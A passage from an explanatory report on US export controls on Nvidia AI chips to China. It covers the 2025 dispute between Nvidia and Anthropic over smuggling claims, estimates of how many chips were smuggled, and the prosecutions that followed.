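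The administration agreed in July to let H20 sales resume, and in August it granted licences in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators then reportedly told companies not to buy the chips. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the next quarter and blamed geopolitics and growing Chinese competition, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call.

After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump then said he would let approved Chinese customers buy a much stronger chip, the H200, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications case by case. The chips had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff on them. Washington eventually approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

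This time Beijing imposed the limits. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy some H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese chips for running models. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

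On 17 November Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned that month, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, so its sales of advanced chips in China had recovered only slightly.

Huang's supporters can argue that Trump allowed H200 sales too late to undo the damage the controls had done. By then, Beijing had begun steering companies to Chinese chips, which they had spent years adapting to. Washington had also blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, which gave China an obvious reason not to depend on American permission.

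The other reading is that Beijing would have limited Nvidia's sales anyway, once Huawei's chips were good enough. A government that wants its own chip industry has to give it customers, and Beijing's restrictions on the H200 did that. The H200 episode can't settle which reading is right, because nobody can observe what Beijing would have done without the controls. But by 2026 American permission was not enough to restore Nvidia's position, because Nvidia also needed Beijing's consent to sell freely in China.

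Chinese companies, unlike their government, still wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. The orders were worth over $35 billion at list price, more than Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers in the year to January 2025. If Nvidia delivers the cards and Beijing lets them in, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could rise again without H200 sales.

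Huang had also argued that losing China would cost America jobs and tax revenue as well as sales. He estimated that the Chinese market would be worth about $50 billion in 2026. The net cost was probably much smaller. Cloud companies were sold out of Nvidia's chips in late 2025, and factory capacity was one of the constraints, so Nvidia could use at least some of the capacity it would have needed for China to make chips for other customers. Its total revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year before.

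## Were the smuggling claims "tall tales"?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, broke with most of the industry and defended the AI Diffusion rule. On 29 April 2025 it sent BIS a *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, asking the Trump administration to keep and strengthen the rule. Anthropic argued that smugglers were already getting advanced chips into China through shell companies in third countries, and that a worldwide licence requirement would make this harder.

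The next day Anthropic published a shorter version for the public, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), with three requests:

1. Let Tier 2 countries with secure data centres obtain more chips, if their governments sign agreements with Washington to prevent smuggling.
2. Lower the limit of about 1,700 H100s below which a Tier 2 buyer needed no licence. Anthropic valued such an order at about $40 million and warned that smugglers could place several orders just under the limit.
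3. Give BIS more money for enforcement.

Anthropic did not propose a new figure for the limit. Its request on tiers would have loosened the rule for some countries, but on strict terms. A country with a high risk of smuggling would have had to align its export controls with Washington's and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military before it could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.

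Anthropic wrote that smugglers hid processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed GPUs "alongside live lobsters". Nvidia replied through CNBC on Thursday 1 May, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions*, though other accounts often date the reply to April. Nvidia's spokesperson said American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in such ways. Nolan (2025) reports in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* that the spokesperson also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic stood by its submission and called the smuggling problem "well-documented".

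### Baby bumps and lobsters

Both incidents happened. In November 2022, Chinese customs officers stopped a woman entering Zhuhai from Macau with 202 Intel personal-computer processors and nine iPhones under a false belly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly*. She was trying to avoid import tax, not American export controls, according to TechEBlog's *China Customs Woman Smuggle Intel CPUs Fake Pregnancy*.

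Five months later, on 28 April 2023, officers searched a car leaving Hong Kong and found about 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 graphics cards in the boot, according to Hong Kong Customs (2023). The cards were an Nvidia model launched in 2014 that sold for about $160, according to PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs*. All 70 would have cost about $11,000, less than half the price of one H100 by Anthropic's figures.

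Nvidia was therefore wrong to treat the stories as inventions, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled* pointed out at the time that Anthropic was citing real cases. But Anthropic had presented them as ways of evading export controls, although neither shipment contained advanced AI chips. Nvidia was right that nobody had hidden a large AI server under a fake belly, though Anthropic had not claimed otherwise.

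### Singapore and South Korea

Anthropic also cited much larger cases in its comment. It wrote that prosecutors in Singapore had accused local firms of a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The Reuters report that Anthropic cited describes this as a fraud case. Singapore had charged three men with misleading server suppliers, and its government said in March 2025 that it did not yet know where the servers had ended up.

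The amount does fit AI hardware. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling from the American research group Epoch AI, contains two entries that appear to describe this case. They add up to $390 million and cover about 15,600 H100s at $25,000 each. That is nearly a third of the country cap.

The South Korean case is much weaker evidence. Anthropic wrote that smugglers had sent 53,000 "banned American chips" worth $12 million to China through a South Korean company. That comes to about $226 a chip, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100. Anthropic's source, Tom's Hardware's *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China*, says the chips converted analogue signals to digital ones. South Korean customs officers described them as communications chips with possible weapons uses, according to Asia Business Daily's *Domestic Dealer Company Smuggling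 'Semiconductor IC Chips' to China Caught by Customs*.

The smuggling also began in August 2020, more than two years before Washington restricted AI chips. South Korea was in Tier 1, which the Diffusion rule largely spared. The case shows that a company in an allied country could supply China illegally for three years, but it is not evidence of how many AI chips were reaching China.

Anthropic had better support in press reporting. It cited a January 2025 article in The Information, a technology news site, for its claim that several smuggling operations regularly made deals worth more than $100 million.

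### Huang's denial

On 17 May, four days after the administration announced the rescission, Huang went further than Nvidia's spokesperson, telling Bloomberg in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He said that a Grace Blackwell system, Nvidia's newest, weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a pocket or backpack. He added that buyers monitored themselves carefully because they wanted to keep buying Nvidia's technology.

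Size is a weak argument against the smuggling claims, because freight companies carry heavier machines across borders every day. Smugglers can ship a server openly as long as they conceal the final buyer. Huang's example was also one of Nvidia's largest products, a system with as many as 72 GPUs. Nvidia's chips also go into much smaller servers, and many of the smuggling cases involve these or separate chips.

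His point about self-monitoring is stronger. A buyer that Nvidia or BIS catches diverting chips may lose access to the next generation. Nvidia later told Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, that it gives no service or support to diverted systems and that its checks had led to prosecutions. These are real deterrents, but they do not rule out that diversion was happening.

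Public evidence of diversion already existed when Huang spoke. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of restricted Nvidia chips in China, and a vendor told the New York Times about a single order of 2,000 chips, according to Epoch AI. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received, according to Fortune (2025). Singapore's investigation was also under way.

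Huang's position would have been easier to defend if he had said that American courts had not yet established a large smuggling case. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) described a guilty plea entered five months after his denial as the first of its kind.

### How many chips reached China?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. In June 2025 the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) published an estimate for 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to 2025, and Epoch AI published its own estimate in April 2026.

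| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | equal to 452,000 H100s | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | equal to 660,000 H100s | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Even the low end of its range is nearly six times the rule's cap for a single country.

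Epoch AI's figure combines two estimates, with more weight on the first. For the first, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total to account for claims that might be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then adjusted for smuggling that bypassed these sellers, which gave about 700,000.

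The weakest step is the allowance for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that 10% to 80% of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25%, a figure it based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true total would be eight times as large at a 10% detection rate as at an 80% rate.

Two unproven cases make up almost nine-tenths of the list. One is an American prosecution over Super Micro servers. The other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, of which Nvidia's inspections found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's model allows that none did.

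The three estimates are also not fully independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method for its grey-market calculation.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries often record the same trade differently, so the gap does not prove smuggling, but large-scale smuggling through Malaysia would produce a gap like this. The Washington research group C4ADS (2026) also found signs of diversion in six months of government records and concluded that its count almost certainly understated the true volume.

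The exact number of smuggled chips remains very uncertain. But Huang's denial could be right only if the reporters, prosecutors and researchers were all wrong, and by late 2025 people were admitting to smuggling in court.

### Charges and convictions

The largest cases differ widely in how much anyone has proved.

| Case | Scale | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers, New York | $2.5 billion alleged | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
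| Owner of a California technology company | more than $300 million alleged | Arrested |
| Hao Global, Texas | at least $160 million, including attempts | Owner and company pleaded guilty |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 servers allegedly sent to China | Nine people indicted |

The Texas case is the clearest. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The case covered H100s and H200s that they exported or tried to export between October 2024 and May 2025. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China. At Anthropic's price for an H100, those chips would be worth about $42 million, so the $160 million probably includes many chips that never reached China.

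In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that one of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder, pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* notes that neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

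Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many Nvidia-based servers reached China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment gives a specific value, $510 million, only for the servers that arrived in April and May 2025, although prosecutors allege that most of the rest were diverted too. If the prosecutors are right, smugglers were moving the $510 million in servers into China in the same two months that Nvidia ridiculed Anthropic and Huang denied any diversion.

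The California and Taiwan cases remain accusations. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports an arrest, and EconoTimes describes the Taiwanese indictment over servers with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 chips.

Some smuggling attempts failed, which partly supports Nvidia's confidence in its partners. Gerut describes an alleged attempt in October 2023 to buy 750 servers for $170 million, which one company's compliance checks stopped. In a Florida case, prosecutors said that 400 older Nvidia chips reached China but that law enforcement blocked two further shipments.

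The known cases only weakly support Anthropic's request for a lower licence-free limit. Cases of fewer than 1,700 chips account for about 1% of the chips on Epoch AI's list. A lower limit might still have been useful once the rule was in force, because large smugglers would have had a reason to split their orders among many small companies. But the worldwide licence requirement would probably have mattered more, because a company importing on Megaspeed's scale would have had to explain its purchases to BIS before it received most of its chips.

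Huang abandoned the denial on 3 December 2026, after returning as Nvidia's chief executive. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the Senate Banking Committee (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China.

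Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Senators also questioned him about Megaspeed and his personal relationship with a former executive there.

### What each company stood to gain

Nvidia had a reason to play down smuggling. It earns the same from a chip that stays in Malaysia as from one that goes on to China, and evidence of diversion strengthens the case for restricting its sales. Nolan reports that, around the time of the exchange, Huang also said the rule would force the American chip industry to "retreat from the rest of the world". That was an exaggeration, since close allies and approved companies could still have bought large numbers of chips.

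Anthropic competes with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, and it told BIS that a chip shortage was holding back American AI companies. Limits on foreign buyers would have left more chips for companies like Anthropic, so it had a plausible motive to manipulate regulators, as Nvidia accused it of doing.

But Anthropic made its requests through BIS's public comment process, while Nvidia was lobbying officials in private. Anthropic also disagreed with a trade group that included Amazon, one of its main investors. Anthropic's commercial interest in export controls has no bearing on whether the smuggling took place.

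Nvidia and Anthropic continued to do business with each other. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* noted during the quarrel that Anthropic already used Nvidia's hardware. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which planned to use up to a gigawatt of computing capacity built on Nvidia's systems.

The investment did not change Anthropic's position on exports. In January 2026, as Washington prepared to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea "crazy" and likened it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).
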